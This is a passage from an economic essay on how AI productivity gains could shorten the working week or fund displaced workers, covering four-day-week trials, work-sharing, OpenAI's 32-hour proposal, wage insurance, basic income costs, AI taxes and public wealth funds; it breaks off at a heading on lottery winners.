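These estimates cover only the workers. Jarosch and colleagues also counted the lower income of capital owners and the lower tax revenue. Assuming that output per hour would stay the same, they found that any limit below 43 hours caused a small net loss. Output per hour might rise, since people in Germany who work shorter hours tend to earn more per hour. But they also differ from people who work longer hours in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the same people would produce more per hour if they worked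 less.

In a 2024 survey of Americans by Jarosch and colleagues, the share who wanted to work more was much larger than in Germany. Lachowska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by using payroll records from Washington State to see which employers people moved to. If workers regularly leave one employer for another that pays the same hourly wage but offers longer hours, they probably wanted the longer hours.

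Lachowska and colleagues estimate that prime-age workers would work an extra hour for only 50% to 60% of their usual wage, or $10 to $12 for someone on $20 an hour. People in low-wage jobs and those working in shops and restaurants were furthest from the hours they wanted. The study's records include part-time workers, whom the German study left out, and this explains some of the difference between the two studies' results.

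A shorter standard week would therefore suit many German engineers but could hurt an American shop assistant who already struggles to get enough shifts. She would need higher hourly pay to benefit from shorter hours.

### Unions, employers and the law

Americans once worked from first light to dark, or more than 70 hours a week, according to research by the economist Robert Whaples described in Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024). Labour unions made the eight-hour day one of their main demands after the Civil War, and in May 1886 more than 300,000 workers went on strike for it. A bomb that killed police officers at a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square set the campaign back, and employers and courts turned against the unions. Unions then won shorter hours one trade at a time. In 1916, a threatened national rail strike led Congress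 to pass the Adamson Act, which gave railway workers an eight-hour day.

Some employers shortened hours without a strike. Henry Ford introduced an eight-hour day in 1914, together with a wage of five dollars a day, and a five-day week in 1926. He expected rested workers to produce as much in five days as in six. He also thought people with free time would buy more, including cars.

The most ambitious attempt at a shorter week came during the Depression. Kellogg's cereal factory in Michigan replaced its three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour ones in 1930 to employ more people. In April 1933, the US Senate passed a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama that would have banned interstate trade in goods made by people working more than 30 hours a week. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration did not want such a rigid limit and put its effort into a broader recovery law, and Black's bill never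 became law.

Congress set the 40-hour threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which took full effect in 1940. The act allows longer weeks, but employers must pay the overtime premium described earlier for hours above the threshold. Many managers and professionals are exempt from this rule. AI speeds up their work most, so lowering the threshold alone would do little to shorten their weeks.

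In *Work Without End* (1988), the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt argues that the defeat of the thirty-hour bill changed what Americans expected from progress. Until then, unions had seen shorter hours as a natural use of rising productivity. Afterwards, government and business promised to create enough full-time jobs through spending and growth, and unions came to accept the 40-hour week. The standard American week has not changed since 1940, which fits his account. But people also used higher incomes to buy houses, cars and appliances, so the political change may have reflected what many workers wanted.

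The postwar decades suggest the same. *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker, 2026) reports that productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, and that around a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s. Baker credits the unions with making sure that workers shared in the growth. Workers took most of their share as pay and benefits, however, and only a little as shorter hours. Unions now represent about one in 20 private-sector workers, according to Common Dreams, so even workers who want a shorter week have far less power to bargain for it.

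### Why Europeans work less than Americans

Europe's shorter hours are sometimes taken as proof that Europeans value free time more. Two well-known economic explanations do without that assumption.

#### Taxes

Edward Prescott attributed most of the gap to taxes in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (2004). In the early 1970s, Germans and French people of working age worked slightly more hours than Americans. By the mid-1990s they worked far fewer, and their taxes had risen. Prescott calculated that income, payroll and consumption taxes together took 59% of the value of extra work in both countries, compared with 40% in the United States.

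His model predicts weekly hours per person of working age:

hours = 68 / (0.68 + 1.54 × *s* / (1 − *t*))

Here *t* is the tax rate and *s* is consumption as a share of output. The 0.68 is the labour share, and the 1.54 measures how much people value free time, which Prescott assumed to be the same everywhere. With American values (*t* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.81), the formula gives about 25 hours, compared with an actual average of 25.9. With German values (0.59 and 0.74), it gives about 20, compared with 19.3. If Germany had the American tax rate and nothing else changed, the formula would give about 26 hours.

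Taxes have such a large effect in the model because the government returns the money to households as benefits and public services. People are therefore about as well off as before and have little need to work more to make up for lost income. But they still keep less of what they earn from each extra hour, so they work less.

#### Unions and regulation

Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote rejected this explanation in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005). Most studies of individual workers find that people respond much less to after-tax pay than Prescott's model requires. The three economists instead emphasised unions and labour law. When unemployment rose in the 1970s and 1980s, European unions campaigned for shorter hours under slogans such as "work less, work all". European Union law now guarantees at least four weeks of paid leave a year, while American federal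 law guarantees none.

They also argued that free time is worth more when other people have it too, since a Friday off is more enjoyable if friends and family are also free. A law or union contract can give many people the same time off, which one person's request for shorter hours cannot do, and the habit may persist long after the original agreement.

High taxes and strong unions tend to occur in the same countries, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing countries. The simplest form of the tax explanation does not fit Scandinavia, where taxes are high but a large share of adults have jobs. Subsidised child care, which those taxes pay for, is one likely reason.

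Very few people in the German survey want more hours, which suggests that unions and laws have not forced Germans to work less than they want. If people could freely choose their hours given their taxes, as in Prescott's model, most would not want fewer hours either. Taxes may help explain why Germans want short weeks, while unions and laws have brought them closer to the hours they want.

### Trials of a four-day week

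A four-day week can keep total working hours the same or reduce them. According to *Alternative work arrangements*, Belgian employees have been able since 2022 to work their usual 38 hours in four days of nine and a half hours. This gives them an extra day off, but the only free time they gain is from one less commute. In the trials that have attracted most attention, employees keep 100% of their pay, work 80% of their hours and aim for 100% of their previous output. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, the plan for a new trial, calls this the "100–80–100" model.

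#### The six-country study

The largest study of this model followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* by Fan, Schor and colleagues, compared their answers before the trial and six months after it began. Each organisation first spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other low-value work, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*.

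In *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, Dolan (2025) reports that the employees worked about five hours less a week on average, rather than the eight that a full day off would suggest. Some cut eight hours or more, and others cut nothing. If a typical week fell from 40 hours to 35, output per hour had to rise by about 14% to keep total output the same.

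The Jerusalem Post reported that work-related burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale from 0 to 10. Mental health improved less, and physical health less still. Employees also slept better, felt less tired and rated their ability to work more highly. They evidently experienced the extra hours as a gain in leisure, since their satisfaction with their time rose by 2 points out of 10, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for satisfaction with household finances, relationships and life as a whole.

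Fan and colleagues compared these changes with answers from about 290 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours, where well-being did not improve. These companies had attended an information session about the trials but decided not to join, and their employees did not know that the surveys were related to a four-day week. The researchers added this comparison only after Nature Human Behaviour had rejected their first version, partly because it had no control group, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

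The control group helps check whether everyone was simply recovering from the pandemic. But companies chose whether to join the trial, and the control group consisted of those that chose not to. Managers who expect a four-day week to work may have more wasteful meetings to cut, healthier finances or better relations with their staff. In reply to a referee, Fan and colleagues accepted that their results probably overstate the effect on an average company.

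The participants were also unusual. Most worked in professional services or non-profit organisations, most had degrees, and about 65% were women. They knew they were in a trial and probably wanted to keep the extra day off, which gave them a reason to report good results. Fan and colleagues point out that people who exaggerate to keep a benefit must value it, and that respondents did not give everything the highest score.

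Employees who cut their hours most also reported the largest improvements. This suggests that free time itself helped, but other explanations are possible. Someone whose workload happened to fall during those six months would work less and feel better even without a four-day week. The preparations also removed tedious tasks, which could improve morale by itself.

More than 90% of the organisations kept the schedule, and their improvements lasted at least a year. A referee had worried that the effect would wear off, but these results suggest that it does not do so quickly. The results do not cover the other organisations, where the experiment may have gone worse.

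#### What happened to output

The trials provide much weaker evidence about productivity. Dolan quotes Fan as saying that revenue, resignations and sick days had improved, but the published study did not analyse company performance. According to Schawbel, businesses that supplied data in an earlier six-month trial of 33 businesses reported an 8% rise in revenue. The trial had no control group, and revenue often rises with inflation or the season. Microsoft's Japanese office reported a 40% rise in productivity from a four-day week, but it also capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people, which it could have done without shortening the week.

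More than 90% of organisations kept the shorter week, which suggests that few of them saw output collapse. But a company might accept a small loss of output if recruitment became easier and fewer people resigned. Success in an office also does not imply success in a hospital, because a nurse whose patient care is cut from 40 hours a week to 32 cannot make up the other eight by cutting meetings.

#### Iceland

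In trials from 2015, Reykjavik's city council and Iceland's national government reduced the working week of more than 2,500 public employees, over 1% of the country's workforce, from 40 hours to 35 or 36 without cutting pay. The trials included staff in offices, nurseries and hospitals. In a 2021 report, the research groups Alda and Autonomy, which favour shorter hours, found that services and productivity stayed the same or improved in most workplaces.

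Iceland's trials cut the working week by only four or five hours, close to the average reduction in the six-country study, although many headlines described them as a four-day week. With the same staff, maintaining output required workers to produce 11% to 14% more per hour. Icelandic unions later negotiated shorter hours, or the right to them, for about 86% of the workforce. Some private-sector workers gained only 35 minutes a week, and hospitals needed extra staff to cover shifts.

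Other research also suggests that workers benefit. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review, found that work–life balance improved significantly in all 11 studies that measured it, and mental health in nine of 11. General health and well-being improved in seven of 12. One study found slightly worse perceived health among blue-collar workers, but none found a statistically significant harm. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people enjoy shorter hours at full pay, but weaker evidence that most employers could afford them.

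### Work-sharing as a remedy for job loss

Work-sharing means cutting everyone's hours instead of cutting jobs. About 150 million Americans now work 1,800 hours a year each, or 270 billion hours in total. Baker imagines that AI raises productivity by a third within a decade, far more than almost any economist expects. He writes that the country could then produce the same output in 180 billion hours, so everyone could keep a job and work 1,200 hours a year.

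His arithmetic is slightly off, because cutting the total to 180 billion hours would require productivity to rise by half. A rise of a third reduces it to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. That is still close to Germany's current average of about 1,330, and it would allow a 30-hour week with seven weeks off a year. If hourly pay also rose by a third, nobody would lose income.

Many attempts to shorten the working week run into problems over pay. If a company cuts the week from 40 hours to 36 and leaves hourly pay unchanged, each hour costs the same and the company can afford to hire people for the missing hours, but its existing employees lose 10% of their pay. If it keeps their weekly pay the same and productivity does not change, each hour costs 11% more, which discourages hiring.

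#### France and Germany

France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in February 1982. Crépon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, compared people who had worked 40 hours or more in March 1981 with those who had worked 36 to 39 and so were not directly affected. The first group were more likely to lose their jobs over the following year. Crépon and Kramarz estimated that the one-hour cut caused 2% to 4% of the affected workers to lose their jobs.

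The government had required employers to keep minimum-wage workers' monthly pay the same, so each hour of their work cost 2.6% more. It had also recently raised the minimum wage by 5%, which brought the total increase in hourly cost to 7.7%. The result is strong evidence against cutting hours at full pay without a matching rise in productivity. It does not measure the effect on total employment, because employers may have hired new people at 39 hours while dismissing some who had worked 40.

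West German unions began negotiating weeks below 40 hours in the mid-1980s, one industry at a time, in the hope of reducing unemployment. Jennifer Hunt compared industries in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999). She found that actual hours fell by nearly as much as standard hours, and that hourly pay rose enough for workers to gain free time without losing income. Employment did not clearly rise and may have fallen.

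AI could make work-sharing easier, because higher productivity would let employers pay more per hour without raising the cost of what they sell. The French and German reforms did not test that situation. But if higher productivity covered the whole cost of a shorter week, the change would protect existing jobs rather than create new ones. Fan and colleagues told the referees that companies in the six-country trials hired fewer people than before, probably because fewer resigned.

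#### The lump-of-labour objection

Economists often object that work-sharing rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to divide. The amount of work depends on costs and spending. If shorter hours make labour more expensive, companies raise prices, sell less and need fewer hours in total, and if AI makes goods cheaper, people buy more, which creates more work.

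Predictions that AI will take all the jobs also treat the amount of work as fixed, so the same objection applies to them. Baker's calculation assumes constant output only to show that a large productivity gain need not cause mass unemployment. If output rises because people buy more, the country needs less work-sharing.

The total amount of work can also be nearly fixed for a while. In the recession of 2009, German exporters lost orders that lower labour costs could not bring back. The government helped pay more than a million people for hours they did not work, and unemployment barely rose although output fell by more than 5%. Such schemes work best when demand will soon recover. If AI permanently removes most of the work in an occupation, the schemes only delay the need for people to find other jobs.

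### OpenAI's 32-hour proposal

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed that governments encourage trials of a 32-hour week. The 13-page document also covers taxes and a public wealth fund, and describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". Employers and unions would run temporary trials with "no loss in pay that hold output and service levels constant" (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*). The hours saved would then become a permanently shorter week, paid time off that employees could save up, or both.

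Workers need to produce 25% more per hour to get 40 hours' worth of output in 32 hours (40/32 = 1.25). Few can do so yet. In the American survey from the summer of 2026 described earlier, only 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. A smaller gain could still shorten the week. With 10% more output per hour, a 40-hour week could shrink to about 36 hours and 20 minutes. The option to save up time off would suit gains of this size better than a four-day week.

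A 25% productivity gain would make up for the hours lost to the shorter week, but the employer could use it in other ways. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each earn $1,500 a week and, before AI, each produce one unit an hour.

| Use of a 25% gain | Employees | Weekly hours | Units a week | Pay per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | $37.50 |
| 32 hours at full pay | 100 | 32 | 4,000 | $37.50 |
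| 36 hours at full pay | 100 | 36 | 4,500 | $33.33 |
| More output | 100 | 40 | 5,000 | $30.00 |
| Fewer employees | 80 | 40 | 4,000 | $30.00 |

The 32-hour week leaves the company no worse off than before. But a competitor that keeps the 40-hour week can charge $7.50 less per unit, and the company's owners give up the extra profit they could have made. OpenAI wants governments to give employers and unions incentives to run the trials, but if the incentive is temporary, the company will still have this disadvantage after the trial ends.

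Schawbel expects competition to turn most of the time saved by AI into more work. He quotes Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, as saying a shorter week will come "no time soon". Dixon argues that companies under pressure from high costs cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours or pass the difference on to customers. Yasmeen Ahmad of Google Cloud, who advises large companies, also sees executives keeping the gains, according to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026).

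Their argument is convincing for a company that can easily sell more, but less so if its customers want only a fixed amount. Dixon's point about costs also assumes that employees produce less in a shorter week, whereas OpenAI's proposal applies only if they produce as much as before. Companies compete for staff as well as customers. In the 33-business trial that Schawbel describes, 42% of employees said they would want a pay rise of 26% to 50% to return to five days. If they meant it, an employer could attract people more cheaply with a four-day week than with higher pay. This advantage would matter most where skilled workers are scarce, and very little where AI has left many people competing for each job.

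Earlier trials left open how many ordinary companies can afford a four-day week. The proposed trials could still show this if they measured output and assigned companies at random to a four-day week or a normal one. Fan told Dolan that governments could use tax credits to persuade companies to accept random assignment. Trials that rely on volunteers would mostly repeat what the six-country study found.

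The proposal has little political support so far. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics question OpenAI's motives. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) notes that neither President Trump nor Congress seemed much interested in regulating AI.

A law or an industry-wide contract would deal with competition more directly, because domestic rivals would have to shorten their weeks too. Prices would then fall less than they could have, and companies that compete with foreign firms could still lose sales. Employers have resisted even small cuts in hours. Spain's government drafted a bill to reduce the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5 at full pay, but business opposition split the governing coalition, according to New Labor Forum. Parliament rejected the bill in September 2025.

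## How people whose work is automated could be paid

People who have lost their jobs have no working week to shorten and need an income from another source. Existing programmes mostly support people for a few months between jobs. If AI makes their next job pay much less, or removes it, governments will need other ways to pay them.

### What a displaced worker loses now

The standard study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They followed people in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left during a large round of layoffs in the 1980s. More than five years later, these people still earned about 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. The losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

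Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury found a smaller but still lasting loss in a 2020 study of Washington State workers who lost their jobs in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Five years later they earned roughly 15% less, mainly because their hourly pay was lower. Their hours had largely recovered, so most had less money and very little extra free time.

People who lose their jobs lose more earnings when many others are also looking for work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men laid off from long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the next 20 years if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. If AI displaced whole occupations quickly, the higher figure would be the better guide.

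#### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance in American states typically replaces about half of a laid-off worker's pay, up to a ceiling, for at most 26 weeks. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $1,200 a week, spends 40 weeks out of work and then takes a job at $900 a week. Over the two years after her layoff, she earns $67,200 less than she would have in her old job. Unemployment insurance pays her $600 a week for 26 weeks, or $15,600, which is less than a quarter of the loss.

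The insurance pays nothing towards the $300 a week she still loses in her new job. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that six months may also be too short for someone who has to train for another occupation. Many people never receive the benefit. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that confusing rules and complicated applications deter eligible workers from applying.

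#### Health cover

Many Americans also lose their health insurance with their job. A federal law, COBRA, usually lets them keep the employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they have to pay the employer's share as well as their own. Family cover cost an average of $26,993 in 2025, of which employees paid $6,850, according to the health research organisation KFF. If the bookkeeper had a typical family plan, her monthly premium would rise from about $570 to $2,300, while her unemployment benefit is $2,600 a month.

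The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme in the United States. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* argues for making health benefits portable between jobs. Without portable benefits, a displaced worker with an adequate cash income could still need a job to get health insurance.

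### Who pays, who receives and when it ends

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Mostly employers, through a payroll tax | Eligible people who lose their jobs | Usually after 26 weeks |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or insured workers | Displaced people who take a lower-paid job | After a fixed period, often two years |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone, or every adult | Only if the law changes |
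| Public wealth fund | Whoever supplies the fund's capital | Usually every citizen | When the fund stops earning returns or the law changes |

#### Wage insurance

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference between a displaced worker's old and new pay. The United States had a small wage insurance scheme within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid workers aged 50 and over half of the difference for up to two years, with a ceiling of $10,000. At 50, the bookkeeper would have received $150 a week in her new job, reaching the ceiling after about 67 weeks. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim.

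This insurance encourages people to go back to work, because they receive it only when they have a new job. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above and just below the age limit and found that eligibility raised employment and earnings in the short run. Anthropic (2026) notes that, on this American evidence, the scheme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

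A scheme limited to workers displaced by AI would have to establish why each person lost their job. If a firm adopts AI, loses a large client, moves some work abroad and lays off a bookkeeper in the same year, nobody can reliably say which change caused the layoff. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar problem. It failed to reach many of the workers it was designed for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Dynan and colleagues suggest looser eligibility tests, such as a mass layoff or falling employment across the occupation.

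In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Robert Litan proposes insurance against disruption from AI and estimates its cost. In 2001, he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers generally. Payments would have ended two years after the layoff, so people who found work sooner would have received them for longer. In its *AI disruption plan*, the think tank Third Way also proposes federal wage insurance, along with a national minimum for unemployment benefits.

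In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous pay for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The bookkeeper would receive $900 a week in benefits, the same as her new job pays, so she would gain nothing by starting it before the benefits ran out. Wage insurance would raise her income in the new job to $1,050 a week, which would restore part of her incentive to start sooner.

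#### Moving from temporary to permanent support

Insurance for people between jobs makes sense only if they can find new ones. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, therefore proposes two schemes. One would extend unemployment benefits and add retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The other would guarantee an income if joblessness became widespread and permanent, with less emphasis on returning people to work.

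Anthropic links its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it favours wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and pay for the basic needs of people who have used them up. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider basic income and public wealth funds, though it is not yet ready to advocate either.

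By this measure, even the extreme 2030 scenario described earlier would not reach the last stage. Unemployment in that scenario stays below the 14.8% the United States recorded in April 2020, but knowledge workers earn much less than they would without AI. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and the labour share, which would show some of this harm.

Governments could also pay people to retire earlier, which would turn a shortage of jobs into leisure more directly. Dynan and colleagues suggest lowering the age for a full state pension, now 67, and for Medicare, the public health insurance that starts at 65. As with work-sharing, this would help displaced people only if they could do the jobs that came free. Public jobs, such as caring for children and old people, would provide an income but no extra free time. In a survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% of Americans said that if machines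 did almost all paid work, they would prefer guaranteed public jobs, while 31% preferred a universal payment.

### What a basic income would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year. American output was roughly $32 trillion a year in mid-2026. If it grew by 2% a year without AI, it would reach $34.6 trillion in 2030 at constant prices. The next table applies the gains from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios.

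| In 2030 | Output | Cost as share of output | Extra income of capital owners due to AI | Tax on that extra income needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $35.2 trillion | 9% | $0.4 trillion | More than 100% |
| Substantial | $37.5 trillion | 9% | $2.6 trillion | More than 100% |
| Extreme | $45.8 trillion | 7% | $11.3 trillion | 29% |

In the substantial scenario, a basic income of this size would cost more than all the extra income that AI brings to owners of capital. Even if the government took all of that extra income, it would still have to raise taxes on income that people would have had without AI. In the extreme scenario, a tax of less than a third on the extra capital income would cover the cost, as long as the tax did not drive away much of the investment that produces the gains.

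The gross cost overstates the burden, because many people would both receive the payment and pay tax to fund it. Say the government covered the cost in the substantial scenario with a flat 8.6% tax on all income. A full-time worker earning $30 an hour, or $62,400 a year, would pay about $5,400 more in tax and receive $12,000, a net gain of about $6,600. Someone with an income of about $139,000 would break even.

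Ignoring other taxes, the worker could cut her week from 40 hours to just over 35 and have as much to spend as before. But if she lost her job to AI, the payment would replace less than a fifth of her old pay. Dynan and colleagues note that even $15,000 a year is slightly below the poverty line for a single person, and estimate that paying everyone that much would cost over $5 trillion. The same payment could therefore let people with jobs work several fewer hours a week while leaving people with no other income in poverty.

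A basic income would have a lower net cost if it replaced existing benefits, but this might hurt the poorest. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, concluded that a basic income would give a much larger share of support to working-age adults without children or disabilities than current programmes do. Disabled people and poor families could lose out unless the government kept their existing benefits or made the basic income larger.

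Paying only people without jobs would cost far less than the basic income. In the extreme scenario, about 20 million Americans would be unemployed. Paying each of them 75% of a $1,200 weekly wage would cost roughly $950 billion a year, or 2% of output. Each would get almost four times as much as from the basic income. But they would lose the money if they took a job, and people with jobs would get no help to work shorter weeks.

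### Why the tax base shrinks

Employers and employees pay a combined payroll tax of 15.3% on most wages, which funds Social Security (the state pension) and much of Medicare. When income moves from wages to profits, the government no longer collects this tax on it. In the extreme 2030 scenario, where workers' total income hardly changes, payroll taxes would raise roughly as much money as without AI, but about a quarter less as a share of the larger output. Meanwhile, average pay among people with jobs would rise, and pensions for new retirees rise with it.

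Profits do bring in other taxes, but at lower rates. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the additional capital income from AI, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9% on the income of the richest fifth of households. They assume that returns on new investments are taxed at about 10%, because companies can deduct much of the investments' cost. Profits from existing assets and unusually high profits are taxed at about 28%. An even mix gives 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

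Total revenue can still grow, because a boom creates much more profit to tax. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years. Federal debt ends up lower by 49% of GDP if the extra income goes only to capital, and by 94% of GDP if rich workers share it. Both figures assume the government does not spend the gain on new benefits. In the extreme 2030 scenario, a 15% tax on the extra capital income would pay for only about half of the $1,000 basic income.

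### Taxing capital and AI companies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could fund a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has proposed moving taxation from payrolls towards corporate income and capital gains, and has also suggested a tax on automated labour. The investor Vinod Khosla has asked whether the United States should tax capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income.

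Higher taxes on capital discourage saving and investment, and companies can move some of their profits abroad. As an alternative, Dynan and colleagues mention a tax on consumption that exempts moderate spending. People who had already made fortunes from AI would pay the tax when they spent the money, but it would raise little from owners who reinvested their gains.

Other proposals tax AI itself. In August 2026, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, introduced a bill to tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was more. These rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas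 such as construction and care.

The opening tax rates could support a jobs programme but not a basic income. Even if taxable AI revenue reached $500 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $15 billion, less than 0.5% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month. A higher rate would raise more but make AI more expensive to use, which would slow both the replacement of workers and the productivity gains. Bill Gates supports taxing tokens and robots because he thinks current taxes encourage employers to replace people with machines.

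Kelly's bill would tax AI use, digital advertising and the "excess profits" of AI companies. It would also provide $30 billion of initial funding, which the new fund would repay. By late September the bill had no co-sponsors. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and none of the bills that would tax AI companies to help displaced workers had become law.

### A public wealth fund

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can go to citizens. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in them and in other businesses that adopt AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). People would receive income from AI through the fund, even if they owned no shares themselves.

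The usual model is Alaska, which has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska had money to invest because it owned the oil, but the US government doesn't own AI companies. It would have to buy shares in them, obtain shares through a tax, or persuade the companies to give shares away.

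A fund would also have to be enormous to replace wages. To pay $3.24 trillion a year from a 4% return, it would need $81 trillion, or $300,000 for every adult. Norway's public fund, the largest in the world, held about $2 trillion in 2025. Individual investment accounts have the same problem. The government has begun opening accounts for newborn children with a $1,000 deposit. At a 5% real return, that deposit would take 117 years to reach $300,000.

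#### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would obtain the shares through a one-time tax. His bill, released in June 2026, would require AI companies with annual sales above $200 million to hand over 50% of their stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund's estimated value is $7 trillion. The government could spend 5% of this, or $350 billion, each year, enough for about $1,000 a person, which is one month's payment of the basic income considered above.

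Even $1,000 may be optimistic. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms are not profitable. Large American companies typically pay out a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At that rate, the fund could pay about $250 a person.

Sanders also wants the fund's board to use its votes to prevent decisions that would cause widespread job losses. This could conflict with paying dividends, because if the board stopped companies from selling AI that replaced workers, more people would keep their wages but the fund would earn less. Sanders's bill, like Kelly's, had no co-sponsors by late September.

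The idea of public ownership has some support on the right too. In June, President Trump said that the public could become a partner in AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

### Musk's "universal high income"

Elon Musk promises much more than $1,000 a month. In remarks collected in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he says work will be optional within 10 to 20 years. He expects "universal high income" and an end to poverty, so people will not need to save.

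These remarks leave out how large the income would be, who would pay it, who would qualify and what people would live on until it arrived. Musk may mean that robots will make goods cheap enough for a small payment to buy a comfortable life. But somebody will own the robots, and a person who owns nothing and has no job would still have no income, however cheap goods became.

Suppose "high" means $62,400 a year, the full-time pay of the worker above. Giving that to every American adult would cost almost $17 trillion, or 37% of output and about two-thirds of all capital income in the extreme 2030 scenario. Musk expects a much larger economy than that, and the cost could become manageable if output grew several-fold. Governments would still need a way to collect the money. No country has passed a law that would provide this income, so advising people not to save is risky.

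### Do people work less when they receive money?

A payment that does not depend on work has only the income effect, so theory predicts that people will use some of it to work less. Experiments, lotteries and Alaska's dividend give an idea of how much less.

#### The OpenResearch trial

In the largest recent American experiment, 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran it in Texas and Illinois. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes.

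In the first results, published in 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about eight working days a year. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount, and the share of recipients in the labour force was two percentage points lower. Recipients spent the largest part of the freed time on leisure and smaller parts on other activities such as travel and managing money. On average, they did not find better jobs.

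Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, and their income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year, or about 13 cents for each extra dollar. They used most of the money for consumption, saving and paying off debt.

#### The German pilot

A German pilot found no measurable fall in how much recipients worked. The association Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 and compared them with 1,580 others. Everyone in both groups was aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a low or middle income. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients changed jobs more often and were more satisfied with their working lives.

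With only 122 recipients, the pilot could easily have missed a fall of about an hour a week. The participants also knew the money would stop after three years, as in the American trial. Quitting a job or moving permanently to part-time work is risky if the income will end. Both trials may therefore underestimate the response to a lifelong payment.

#### Lottery winners

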